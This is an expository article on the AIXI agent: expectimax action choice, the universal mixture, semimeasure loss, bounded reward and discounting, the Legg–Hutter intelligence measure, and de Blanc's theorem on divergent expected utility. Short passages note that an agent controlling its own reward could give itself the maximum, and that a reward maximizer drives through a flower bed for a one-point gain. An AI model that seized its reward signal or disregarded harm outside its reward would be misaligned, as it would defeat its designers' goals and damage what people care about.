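# Reward in AIXI: its range, its place in the percept, and reward maximization as a specification of goals

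## How AIXI chooses actions

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action when the probabilities of every outcome are known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies probabilities when the true ones are unknown. The name joins "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for those substitute probabilities.

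No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful as a point of reference. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe it as a theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. AIXI also has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this score sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

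AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it learns from a numerical reward. It chooses actions solely to maximize its expected sum of rewards. Much of the later argument about AIXI depends on where the reward enters the definition and what range of numbers it may take, though both look like minor details.

### Actions, percepts and environments

At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward may be very sparse. For example, a chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

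The history before step $t$, $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$, is the sequence of past actions and percepts. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, including those that never occur. Most practical reinforcement learning methods compress the past into a state, such as the position on a chessboard, and assume that it holds everything relevant to the future. AIXI does not assume this and bases its decisions on the complete history, so it never faces the same situation twice.

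An environment is whatever produces the percepts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, where the environment reads them, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Environments must be chronological, meaning that a percept may depend on anything before it but not on later actions.

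One can write an environment as a deterministic program $q$ that takes actions as input and prints percepts, or as a probability rule $\nu$, where $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability that the environment responds to the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ with the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. The two forms are interchangeable because a random environment amounts to a weighted collection of deterministic programs, and the probability of a percept sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it.

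### Value

To compare policies, AIXI needs a single number for each. A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, and two policies cannot be ranked by their totals if both are infinite. The usual remedy is either a horizon, which is a last step $m$ after which rewards no longer count, or a discount, which is a list of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ with a finite total that multiply the rewards of successive steps.

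Following Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, one can write the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \Big[ \sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t}\, a_{t:k}) \; r_k \Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$$

The outer sum runs over future steps $k$. For each step, the inner sum runs over every sequence of percepts that could arrive between now and then, and multiplies the reward $r_k$ at the end of the sequence by the sequence's probability under $\nu$. The policy $\pi$ prescribes the actions $a_{t:k}$. The fraction in front of the bracket applies the discount. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the sum of the remaining discount weights, turns the total into a weighted average, so rewards between 0 and 1 give a value between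 0 and 1. A horizon is a discount with weight 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards. The formulas below use a horizon because they are easier to read without the weights.

### AIμ, the agent with the true probabilities

Write $\mu$ for the true environment. AIμ is the agent that has $\mu$ from the start and maximizes value in it. Its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \mu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\, a_{t:m}).$$

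The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability of one particular future, given the history and a sequence of actions. The bracket before it holds the total reward in that future. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts the environment might return at one step, and each $\max$ picks the best action at one step. The leading $\arg\max$ returns the best first action rather than its value. Computer scientists call this pattern of alternating averages and maxima expectimax.

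The maxima and averages alternate because the agent will have seen $e_t$ before it chooses $a_{t+1}$. Placing the maximum over $a_{t+1}$ inside the average over $e_t$ lets $a_{t+1}$ depend on $e_t$. If all the maxima came first, the formula would describe an agent that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and does not adjust them to the percepts it receives.

Looking ahead to the horizon, and not only to the next reward, is equally important. Hutter's example is a series of chess games with a reward of 1 only at the end of a won game. An agent that maximized only the next reward would play terribly, and a finer reward, such as a count of the pieces on the board, would not fix this. The tree of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps to go, it has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, endpoints.

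Hutter considered this part of the theory unremarkable. If $\mu$ is known, the best action can be calculated. The problem is harder in the usual case, where $\mu$ is unknown.

### The universal mixture

AIXI replaces $\mu$ with a weighted sum of every environment in a very large class:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)} \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of all lower semicomputable environments. A probability is lower semicomputable if some program can approach it from below, with ever better estimates, though the program may never indicate how close it has come. $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can simulate all others. (Strictly, one lists all the machines that define such environments, and $K$ measures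 the shortest program that prints the environment's place in the list.)

Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. Every environment in the class gets a positive weight. Hutter presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest.

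The powers of two have a concrete origin. Feed a universal computer a stream of fair coin flips, and the chance that the stream begins with one particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Hutter's 2012 article uses this to put the whole definition of AIXI in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_t + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

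Everything to the left of the last sum is the expectimax calculation of AIμ, and the last sum replaces $\mu$. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, when run on the universal computer $U$ with actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$, print exactly the percepts received so far followed by the future percepts being considered. Weighting by program length $\ell(q)$ instead of $K$ makes little difference, because every program has an equivalent whose length matches its complexity up to a constant.

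AIXI's learning takes place entirely in that last sum. Programs that would not have printed the actual past drop out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. When environments are probability rules, the weights change gradually, with those that gave the actual percepts a high probability gaining weight and the others losing it. Because the reward is part of the percept, each hypothesis predicts the reward along with the rest of the percept. AIXI therefore begins with high uncertainty about both the reward function and how the environment behaves, as *From AGI to ASI* notes.

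Hutter reports in his 2003 exposition that the predictions of $\xi$, which AIXI uses in place of the true environment $\mu$, converge to those of any computable $\mu$, but only along the history that actually occurs. AIXI may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. Hutter describes two environments in which one first action leads to reward 1 forever and the other leads to reward 0 forever, with the actions swapped between the environments. No agent can do well in both without knowing in advance which one it is in.

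### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two environments are possible. Environment A has a 2-bit description and so a weight of 1/4, while environment B has a 3-bit description and so a weight of 1/8. Their shares of the total weight are 2/3 and 1/3. The agent lives for two steps and has two actions, "steady" and "risky". Steady gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments. Risky always gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

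For a single step the choice is easy. "Steady" is worth 0.4, and "risky" is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33. With two steps there are more plans to compare:

| Plan | Sum in A | Sum in B | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, steady | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Steady, risky | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Risky, steady | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Risky, risky | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Risky, then risky again if it paid, otherwise steady | 0.4 | 2 | 0.93 |

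The last plan has the highest expected total reward, so the agent begins with "risky", the action that looked worse over one step. A first reward of 0 eliminates B and a first reward of 1 eliminates A, so the agent can choose its second action to suit the environment it is in. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could choose only among the first four rows, and would take "steady" twice.

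Using the raw weights of 1/4 and 1/8 gives 0.30 for "steady" twice and 0.35 for the winning plan. Both values shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

AIμ would do better only in A, where it would choose "steady" twice and collect 0.8. The learning agent collects 0.4 there because it uses one action to find out which case it is in. In B both collect 2.

### Programs that stop answering

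Both environments in the example always return a percept. Many programs do not. A program may print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another, and a probability rule built on such programs leaves some probability unassigned. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a semimeasure: the probabilities of all the ways a sequence can continue may add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which the two are always equal. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss, which after history $h_{<t}$ and action $a_t$ is

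$$L_{\nu}(h_{<t}\, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t).$$

The missing probability is the chance, under $\nu$, that no further percept comes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example with binary sequences and no actions. The empty sequence has probability 1, but "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing at the first symbol. No more is lost after that, because each nonempty sequence has the same probability as its two continuations combined.

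AIXI cannot be restricted to environments that always return a percept, because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. This follows from the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. An algorithm can list all the candidate environments, but none can list only those that always return a percept. AIXI therefore has to include them all, which makes $\xi$ itself a semimeasure.

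One could rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, list the rescaled version of Solomonoff's mixture as not lower semicomputable, so it lacks the property that made the original a member of the class it mixes over. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to reassign the lost probability.

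The value function needs no special rule for the missing probability. It sums only over percepts that arrive, so a future in which they stop contributes nothing from that point on, as if every later reward were 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance at each use that the percepts end before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability, called the semimeasure loss, as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death.

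The loss also affects how hard AIXI is to approximate by computer. In a 2012 article, Hutter described AIXI's actions, for a fixed lifetime, as limit-computable, which means that some algorithm produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter proved that the actions are not limit-computable when the horizon is infinite and value is defined as in Hutter's 2005 book, where rewards count only along histories that never break off. They recovered limit-computability by also counting the rewards that arrive before a break, as the value function above does, and by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

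## Reward inside the percept, in a bounded interval (2000–2007)

By convention, AIXI's reward arrives as part of the percept, lies within fixed limits, and has a finite total over time, and nothing else in a history counts toward value. Hutter set out the core of this scheme in his 2000 report, where he calls the reward "credit", and defined AIXI at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). In 2007 he and Shane Legg turned AIXI's objective into a measure of intelligence, and their paper is the most explicit of the three works about the limits on reward.

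### Why the environment computes the reward

Hutter starts with a symmetrical setup in which two machines read each other's output. He breaks the symmetry by splitting each of the agent's inputs into a regular part, the observation, and a credit, and by making the sum of credits the agent's goal. He does this because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The environment may still learn from the agent, and could even treat part of the agent's output as a credit, but only the agent has to learn.

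Hutter also had a practical reason. AI systems should be useful to humans, but except in special cases nobody knows the utility function or the environment in advance. A designer who cannot write the goal into the agent's program may still recognise a good result and reward it.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reach the same design by elimination. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even dogs and cats lack. They instead adopt the method people use to train animals, which is to reward selected behavior. They add a channel to the agent's input that carries a single number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always seeks more reward, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever earns the reward,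 which the environment determines. A known drawback of the method in animal testing is that an observer cannot easily tell whether an animal failed to solve a task or failed to understand what the task was.

In their example, a player repeatedly guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins for each correct guess. When the game is modeled as an environment, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 0 or 1 dollar. With fair coins, guessing 1 wins half the time, while guessing 0 and guessing 2 each win a quarter of the time. A human player who knows the rules only has to find out whether the coins are biased. AIXI would also have to learn that it is rewarded for guessing the number of heads correctly, because the same probability rule $\mu$ generates both the coins' behavior and the payments.

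In the usual textbook model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of moving between the environment's states depend on the action, and a separate function $R$ assigns a reward to each state. A planner that has $R$ can look up the reward of a state it has never visited. Hutter shows that the equations for AIμ become those of a Markov decision process if the entire history counts as the state. $R$ then returns the reward in the latest percept. The equivalence is only formal, because a history never repeats and the agent therefore never returns to a state whose reward it has recorded. AIXI instead has to predict rewards using the programs in its mixture that reproduced the earlier rewards correctly.

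Learning the goal in this way can be slow. Hutter considers environments in which exactly one of $N$ possible actions earns a credit of 1 and all others earn 0. A planner that knew the reward function would choose the right action immediately. An unbiased agent without it has to try the actions one by one, and whatever order it uses, the right action comes last in one of these environments. With 16-bit actions, $N$ is 65,536, so the agent may fail 65,535 times.

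A teacher can get around the problem by putting solved examples in the agent's observations. The agent then needs rewards only to learn that it should imitate them. Hutter argues that AIXI learns to learn from examples very quickly, within a constant number of steps.

### What the limits on reward are for

In the 2000 report, credits are real numbers from some set $C$, and many of the examples use only 0 for "error" and 1 for "correct". Hutter imagines an agent with a video camera for input, a screen for output and one bit of credit per step. He roughly estimates a lifetime of up to $2^{32}$ steps and about $2^{16}$ bits of input and output per step, so the credit is one bit in about 65,000. AIXI's hypotheses have to reproduce all of the input, although only the credit bits determine how good a future is.

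In Legg and Hutter's definition, rewards are always rational numbers between 0 and 1, and the set of possible percepts is finite. One of their examples has three percepts: "cold" with reward 0, "warm" with reward 1 and "hot" with reward 0.3.

With finitely many actions and percepts and a finite horizon, the tree of possible futures has finitely many branches, so the maximum in the expectimax formula exists and there is a best action. If the environment is known and computable, an algorithm can find that action. Hutter remarks that an infinite set of words would be ideal, but that one would first have to prove that the maxima still exist.

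The lower limit on reward is used in AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs up to a length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps before every action. Its computation time per action is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which is finite but far too large for practical use. Hutter proves that AIXItl is more intelligent, in his formal sense, than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

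Each program outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the reward the program can expect from now on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A bad program could be chosen because its rating is too high. To prevent this, AIXItl searches through formal proofs up to a fixed length before it starts, and admits only programs proven never to give a rating above the expected reward under $\xi$.

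The AIXItl construction needs rewards that are never negative. If a program runs out of time, AIXItl gives it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action. With nonnegative rewards, that rating cannot be too high. If rewards could fall to −1, a program with 100 steps left could receive a total of −100, and a rating of 0 would be too high.

Non-negative rewards also make it possible to find honest ratings. An algorithm can approach $\xi$ only from below, by discovering more and more programs that print a given future. If every reward is 0 or more, each discovery raises the weighted reward total or leaves it unchanged, so stopping early never gives an overestimate. With negative rewards, a later discovery could lower the total, so an earlier estimate could be too high.

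The upper limit stops rare or distant events from dominating the expected reward. Without a limit, a very unlikely future could outweigh all the others if its reward were large enough, which is the general problem with unbounded utilities.

### Three ways to keep the total finite

In the 2000 report, Hutter keeps the total reward finite by limiting the agent to a long lifetime of $T$ steps. He stresses that he does this mainly because the best policy may not converge as $T$ grows, rather than for computability.

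For example, suppose an agent can either wait or collect at each step. If it collects after waiting $n$ steps, it receives a reward of $n/(n+1)$, and every other reward is 0. An agent with 10 steps should wait 9 times and collect 0.9. With 100 steps, it should wait 99 times and collect 0.99. As the number of steps grows, the best policy approaches waiting forever, but an agent that waits forever collects nothing.

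In some environments the lifetime makes no difference. If the world consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess with at most $l$ moves each, any horizon of at least $l$ steps leads to the same choices. Hutter notes that one can safely let the horizon grow without limit in this case.

Changing the length of the lifetime can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936. The totals are equal at step 640, so the second agent ranks higher only if the lifetime is longer than that.

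Discount weights raise the same difficulty. With geometric discounting, the reward $i$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is 10 steps away and about 0.004 when it is 100 steps away. The agent plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 20 here. When values are divided by the sum of the weights, the steady agent has value 0.9 for every $\gamma$, but the exploring agent has value $0.2 + 0.8\,\gamma^{80}$, which is 0.21 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.94 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

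Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, but a free parameter that changes how agents rank would give them many definitions. They also objected that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking 5 steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Legg and Hutter consider $1/i^2$ a better candidate for the weight of step $i$. These weights have a finite sum and no fixed horizon. About half of the weight remaining after step 100 falls on the next 100 steps, and about half of that remaining after step 1,000 falls on the next 1,000, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age $k$ seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. They credit Hutter's 2005 book with the point that such weights remove the need to choose a global time scale.

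Their final choice drops the weights altogether and restricts the environments. Discounting does two jobs, they observe: it makes the sum finite, and it expresses how much sooner is better than later. Both jobs can pass to the environment if its rewards may never add up to more than 1. For such a reward-summable environment, value is just the expected sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\Big) \le 1.$$

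One of their environments gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ at step $k$ whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The possible rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. An agent that takes ten steps to discover the pattern can earn at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, from then on, so this environment strongly favors quick learners. Another reward-summable environment could give nothing until step 1,000,000 and then a reward of 1. An environment that gives 0.9 at every step is not reward-summable, because its total exceeds 1 at the second step.

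The rule makes every value finite, but it does not guarantee a best policy. In the waiting environment the agent receives a single reward below 1, so the environment qualifies, yet waiting one more step always pays more. The devices give these answers there:

| Device | Steps to wait before collecting |
|---|---|
| Lifetime of 10 steps | 9 |
| Lifetime of 100 steps | 99 |
| Weights $0.95^i$ | 4 |
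| Weights $1/i^2$ | 1 |
| Total of at most 1, no weights | No best number |

Critics told Legg and Hutter that a cap on total reward is unrealistic because, although an artificial game can respect one, there is no reason to expect the universe to. They reply that the universe contains no rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. Strictly, a model should have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The cap would then be a property of the goal system. Legg and Hutter fold the goal system into the environment for simplicity. Putting it inside the agent would defeat the purpose, since a perfect agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum.

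Later papers kept the idea but changed the rule. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) suggests limiting the $n$th reward to between $-2^{-n}$ and $2^{-n}$, which permits negative rewards and still keeps the total between −1 and 1. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environment. Value can then be undefined, so the paper considers only environments in which it is always defined. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, their running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

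### The Legg–Hutter measure

The cap on total reward allows a single score for an agent across all environments. Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, according to which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ is the class of all computable reward-summable environments and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity from the definition of AIXI. The formula has no separate term for a goal, because each environment contains its own rule for paying rewards. Every value lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Without a common limit, one environment with enormous payments could decide the whole comparison.

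Narrow skill adds little to an agent's score on this scale. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in the chess environment, but that environment is complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic program that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it does reasonably well in many simple environments.

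Another of their environments rewards planning. At step $k$ the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for a reward of 0. If it climbs, it can slide down at the next step for a reward of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is now the number of that next step. An agent that compares only the next reward rests forever, because climbing gives 0. Over steps 1 and 2, resting gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 0.25.

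The measure derives from AIXI. In 2000 Hutter called one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected credit under $\xi$ is at least as high at every step and after every history. AIXI ranks highest by construction, since it maximizes that quantity. The 2007 measure replaces this ordering with a number, and AIXI again ranks highest. Because $K$ is not computable, nobody can calculate the number exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the finite reward sum as a technical constraint. According to the paper, the measure's advantage over the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails, is that its continuous scale can show gradual progress.

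### Indifference to everything except reward

Because rewards alone enter the sum, AIXI assigns the same worth to any two histories with the same rewards. Grouping the possible futures by their rewards makes this visible. For a policy that prescribes the actions $a_{t:m}$, the expected total up to the horizon $m$ is

$$\sum_{r_t \dots r_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m) \Big[ \sum_{o_t \dots o_m} \xi(o_t r_t \dots o_m r_m \mid h_{<t}\, a_{t:m}) \Big].$$

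The bracket holds the probability of one sequence of rewards, summed over every sequence of observations that could accompany it. The observations affect the probability of the rewards but not their value.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. It can take the road, with a 95% chance of success, or drive through a flower bed, with a 96% chance. The road has a value of 0.95 and the flower bed 0.96, so the robot drives through the flowers. If both chances were 95%, the two routes would have equal value. Hutter suggests breaking ties by taking the lexicographically first option, which here would be whichever route the designer listed first.

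The flowers matter to the robot only if they affect its later rewards. If their owner gives it an extra reward of 0.5 the next day for an undamaged bed, the road is worth 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 and the robot takes it. By the same calculation, AIXI can pursue almost any goal if a reward-giver consistently rewards that goal, but the agent gives no weight to anything that does not affect its rewards.

Legg and Hutter describe the extreme case, a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. Predicting it is very hard, but every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing. They therefore distinguish complexity from difficulty. The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ depend on the length of an environment's description, even if most of the description concerns things that never influence the reward.

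This indifference follows from Hutter's view, stated at the start, that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function, and that it is therefore sufficient to study goal-driven systems. If the reward already specifies the whole goal, a second term for other features of the history would be redundant.

### The case for a single formula

The strongest argument for these conventions is their generality. To give AIXI a new task, one changes only the rule that assigns the reward. Hutter devotes much of the 2000 report to showing this for standard problem classes: predicting sequences, playing games such as chess, learning from examples and minimizing functions. The last class includes planning a short route for a travelling salesman, cutting production costs, inventing new materials and painting pictures for a human judge. AIXI can be given the painting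 task even though nobody can write down a formula for a nice painting, because it needs only the judge's score.

Practical approximations gave the argument some support. Hutter's 2012 review describes a program that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman, a simplified form of poker and other games by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are small tasks with clear scores, so the results show that one reward-driven agent can switch between tasks, but they reveal little about goals that are hard to score.

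Researchers still use these conventions. Kim and Lee do so in their 2026 paper on AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future rewards and builds no model of the environment. They define a percept as an observation together with a reward from a finite set of values between 0 and 1. They also use geometric discounting, normalized so that the return stays between 0 and 1.

AIQI depends on these limits. It cannot observe an infinite sum of rewards, so it uses the return over the next $H$ steps. Since no reward exceeds 1, the omitted steps contribute at most $\gamma^H$ to the normalized return. With $\gamma = 0.95$, 90 steps bring the error below 1%. AIQI then rounds the result down to one of $M$ evenly spaced levels. With $M = 10$, a return of 0.47 becomes 0.4. AIQI therefore has to learn to predict only finitely many values, which would be impossible in this form if the return had no upper limit.

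Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (2026) with 12 others. The report treats Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and uses it as a formal basis for discussing how AI might develop beyond the human level. The continuum is based on the Legg–Hutter score, which still counts only expected reward.

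## Why rewards are bounded, and scales with punishment (2007–2021)

AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a program can describe, including some with enormous rewards. If rewards have no upper limit, the expected reward of an action may not exist. Peter de Blanc proved this for very simple agents in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In 2009 he extended the proof to agents that, like AIXI, act and perceive repeatedly.

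His results show why rewards need a limit, but not where that limit should be. From 2010 on, several researchers used intervals that include negative rewards, or punishments. In 2020 Samuel Alexander argued that for some tasks no interval of real numbers is adequate.

### De Blanc's theorem

In the 2007 paper, the environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and seen the outputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits those results. A utility function $U$ gives each output a value, and the expected utility of an untried input $k$ is the sum, over all hypotheses $f$, of the probability of $f$ times $U(f(k))$.

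The theorem's first condition is that the probability of the $n$th hypothesis never falls below some positive computable function of $n$. The probabilities themselves need not be computable. AIXI's weights satisfy this condition because writing out $n$ is one way to describe the $n$th program, which gives its weight a positive computable lower bound. The second condition is that the absolute value of $U$ is always at least as large as some computable function without an upper limit. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. It follows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

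In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc considers policies and sequences of percepts, and the utility function now assigns a real number to each infinite percept sequence. De Blanc calls it "computably unbounded from above" if an algorithm can find, for any level of utility, a finite beginning that guarantees at least that much however the sequence continues. Suppose the agent receives coins until an account closes, and its utility is the number of coins received, or 0 if the account never closes. A million coins followed by the closure guarantees a utility of a million, and more coins before the closure guarantee a higher utility.

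If the utility function is computably unbounded from above over the futures still open to the agent, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or $+\infty$. If it is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either undefined or $-\infty$, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined. In each case, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. The theorem holds after any finite history, so more experience does not solve the problem.

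### How the proof works

A made-up example shows how the sum can diverge. Suppose the $n$th hypothesis about the next reward takes $10n$ bits to describe, so its weight is $2^{-10n}$. The rewards are powers of 100 in one family of hypotheses and towers of powers of ten in another. The towers remain easy to describe because each new level takes only a few more bits.

| $n$ | Weight | Reward $100^n$ | Contribution | Tower of tens | Contribution |
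|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{-10}$ | 100 | 0.098 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | $2^{-20}$ | 10,000 | 0.0095 | $10^{10}$ | 9,537 |
| 3 | $2^{-30}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.00093 | $10^{10^{10}}$ | about $10^{9{,}999{,}999{,}991}$ |

The first family adds up to about 0.11, although its rewards have no upper limit. The second has no finite sum. A designer could try to fix this by giving the towers much smaller weights, but other short programs print numbers that grow faster still. De Blanc's proof rules out every such fix that keeps a computable floor under the weights:

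1. List all programs in order, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before it halts. This function, a relative of the "busy beaver" numbers in computer science, exceeds every computable function $f$ infinitely often. If it did not, $f(n) + c$ would be larger than $B(n)$ for every $n$, given a large enough constant $c$. But a program can be written that finds its own place $m$ in the list and prints $f(m) + c$, so $B(m)$ would have to be at least that large.
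2. Turn each printed number $N$ into an environment. A program searches the finite percept sequences that begin with the agent's actual history until it finds one that guarantees a utility of at least $N$. The environment then returns that sequence one percept at a time, whatever the agent does.
3. Compare the utilities with the weights. The floor under the weights is computable, and so is the construction in step 2. The inverse of the weight of the $n$th such environment therefore has a computable upper limit. By step 1, $B(n)$ exceeds that limit for infinitely many $n$.
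4. For each of these $n$, some environment has a utility of at least $B(n)$ and a weight of at least $1/B(n)$, so it adds at least 1 to the sum. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot be finite.

The environments in step 2 ignore the agent's actions, so the result holds for every policy. Evidence never lowers their probability because they also reproduce the agent's past exactly.

### What a bound repairs and what it costs

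If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each hypothesis contributes at most its weight to a policy's expected utility. The weights add up to at most 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility. If the rewards in the table were capped at 1, all the towers together would contribute less than 0.001.

The total reward over a whole history has to be bounded, so AIXI needs its discount or horizon as well as a bound on single rewards. Discounting alone is not enough, because without that bound an environment can always give rewards that grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

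The drawback of a bounded scale is that it has to flatten somewhere. Suppose a designer wants an agent to compute as many digits of π as possible, and sets the utility of $n$ digits at $n/(n + 1{,}000{,}000)$. A million digits are then worth 0.5, a billion 0.999001 and a trillion 0.999999. The agent will choose a certain billion digits over a 99.9% chance of a trillion, with nothing otherwise, because the gamble is worth only 0.998999. Yet the gamble yields almost a thousand times as many digits on average. A designer who knows the largest possible number of digits can divide by it, which keeps utility proportional to the number of digits. Without a known maximum, any bounded scale that keeps rising will at some point assign barely more utility to much larger amounts.

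De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution and lists three others, including excluding some computable environments and using an uncomputable utility function. His example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which has no upper limit but, he states, has a finite expectation. Complex percept sequences need long programs, and long programs have small weights. For instance, if the $i$th program has weight $2^{-i}$, the thousandth program can produce a utility of at most about 10, plus a constant, and its weight is $2^{-1000}$.

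The third alternative is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends only on percepts the most philosophically questionable one in his paper. He compares it to the idea that people care about their perception of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. His theorem does not cover utility functions that depend on something else, and whether their expected values converge depends on the function.

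### Balanced environments

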